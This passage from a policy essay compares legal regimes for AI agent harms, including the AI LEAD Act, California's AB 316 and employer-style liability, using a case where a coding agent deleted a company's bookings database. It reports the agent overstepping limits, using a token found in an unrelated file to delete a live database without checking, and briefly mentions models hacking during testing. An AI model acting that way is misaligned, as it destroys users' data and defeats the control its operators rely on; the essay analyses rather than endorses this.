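Supporters of developer liability mostly argue that developers should be liable because they have control over the AI. Hawley told a Senate hearing that if an AI agent causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*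 also argues that AI companies themselves should be accountable.

The incidents that prompted the bills probably also influenced this choice. The AI LEAD Act's findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, and the Hawley-Murphy proposal followed a series of hacks by models that their own developers were testing. In those cases, the same company had usually built and deployed the model, so legislators had little need to separate the two roles. They would have needed to separate them if their main example had been a small business whose rented agent deleted its customers' bookings.

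There is also a practical reason to target developers. A few developers supply models to a very large number of deployers, many of them small businesses that couldn't pay a large judgment. A bill that targets a few rich companies is easier to enforce, and probably easier to pass, than one that would make every restaurant with an AI assistant strictly liable.

### The PocketOS deletion under three rules

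Suppose a rental company lost $50,000 on the Saturday its bookings were missing. Assume that its contract with PocketOS doesn't prevent a claim, and that the court allows damages for purely financial loss.

Under negligence law and AB 316, PocketOS couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but the rental company would have to prove that someone was careless. PocketOS would point to its written safety rules and to Railway's process for creating tokens. A jury might find PocketOS half at fault, and Railway and Anysphere a quarter each. California would generally let the rental company collect its whole financial loss from any one of them. If the powerful token had persuaded the jury, PocketOS would use narrower tokens afterward, but if its written rules had nearly won the case, it might just write more rules.

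Under the AI LEAD Act, PocketOS could probably get dismissed from the federal claim because it used a coding agent for coding and did not modify the agent in a way its makers wouldn't expect. The claim would continue against Anysphere, Anthropic or both, and would depend on whether a safer design was available, such as a confirmation step that the agent couldn't skip. Anysphere would then have a strong reason to add such a step to Cursor, which would protect all its customers' systems. The act would give PocketOS no new reason to limit its tokens' permissions, though PocketOS could still face a negligence claim under state law.

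The rental company might not be able to bring the federal claim on its own. Parts of the bill refer to harm to businesses, but the clause on who may sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals.

Under employer-style liability, PocketOS would owe the $50,000 if an engineer would have been careless to do the same thing. It surely would be careless for an engineer to find a token in an unrelated file and delete a live database without checking. The project rules would be no defense. PocketOS would have good reason to narrow its tokens, keep backups elsewhere and choose a cloud provider that delays deletions. Anysphere and Anthropic would risk losing a customer but would owe the rental company nothing under this rule, so they would have less reason to change their products than under the AI LEAD Act.

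### Lawsuits, new rules and innovation

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulations. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, a position much like California's. This position stops a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't determine whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

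That gap is a weakness in the administration's approach. Legal experts told Eastland few precedents address who pays for a rogue agent's damage, or how careful companies must be. Unless Congress passes a new rule, judges will have to decide these questions case by case, mostly under negligence and product liability law. In negligence cases, companies can keep offering their written policies as evidence of care.

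At the end of September, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House that included "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call. The commitment doesn't make anyone liable by itself. But Ohm suggested that the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could be used against AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If the FTC treated broken safety promises the same way, a company that published a policy and ignored it could be worse off than one that published nothing.

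Other objections concern innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. A "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and warns that open-ended liability could produce too many lawsuits. The legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025) criticizes the AI LEAD Act for stating as a finding that chatbots cause harm before any court had ruled on liability for it.

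The concern about lawsuits has some basis, since California's budget analysts expected AB 316 to encourage some additional suits. They estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. Supporters reply that liability, unlike regulation, lets companies choose their own precautions. The argument that liability would make American developers fall behind Chinese ones is less persuasive for products sold in the United States, because foreign developers would be liable for those too. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. But American developers could still be at a disadvantage abroad if liability at home made them slower or more cautious.

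Economists would put the innovation objection differently, arguing that a company may not earn the full value of what its AI agent does because other people benefit without paying. Under strict liability, the example company gives up its agent, which is worth $5 million a year to it but costs $6 million even with the access limits. If the agent also brought other people $3 million a year in benefits, society would lose $2 million a year by giving it up.

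Immunity would be a poor solution because the company would keep the agent but drop the limits. Expected harm would then rise to $10 million a year, more than the total benefits of $8 million. A subsidy of a little over $1 million would persuade the company to keep both the agent and the limits, but the government would have to know which agents deserved one.
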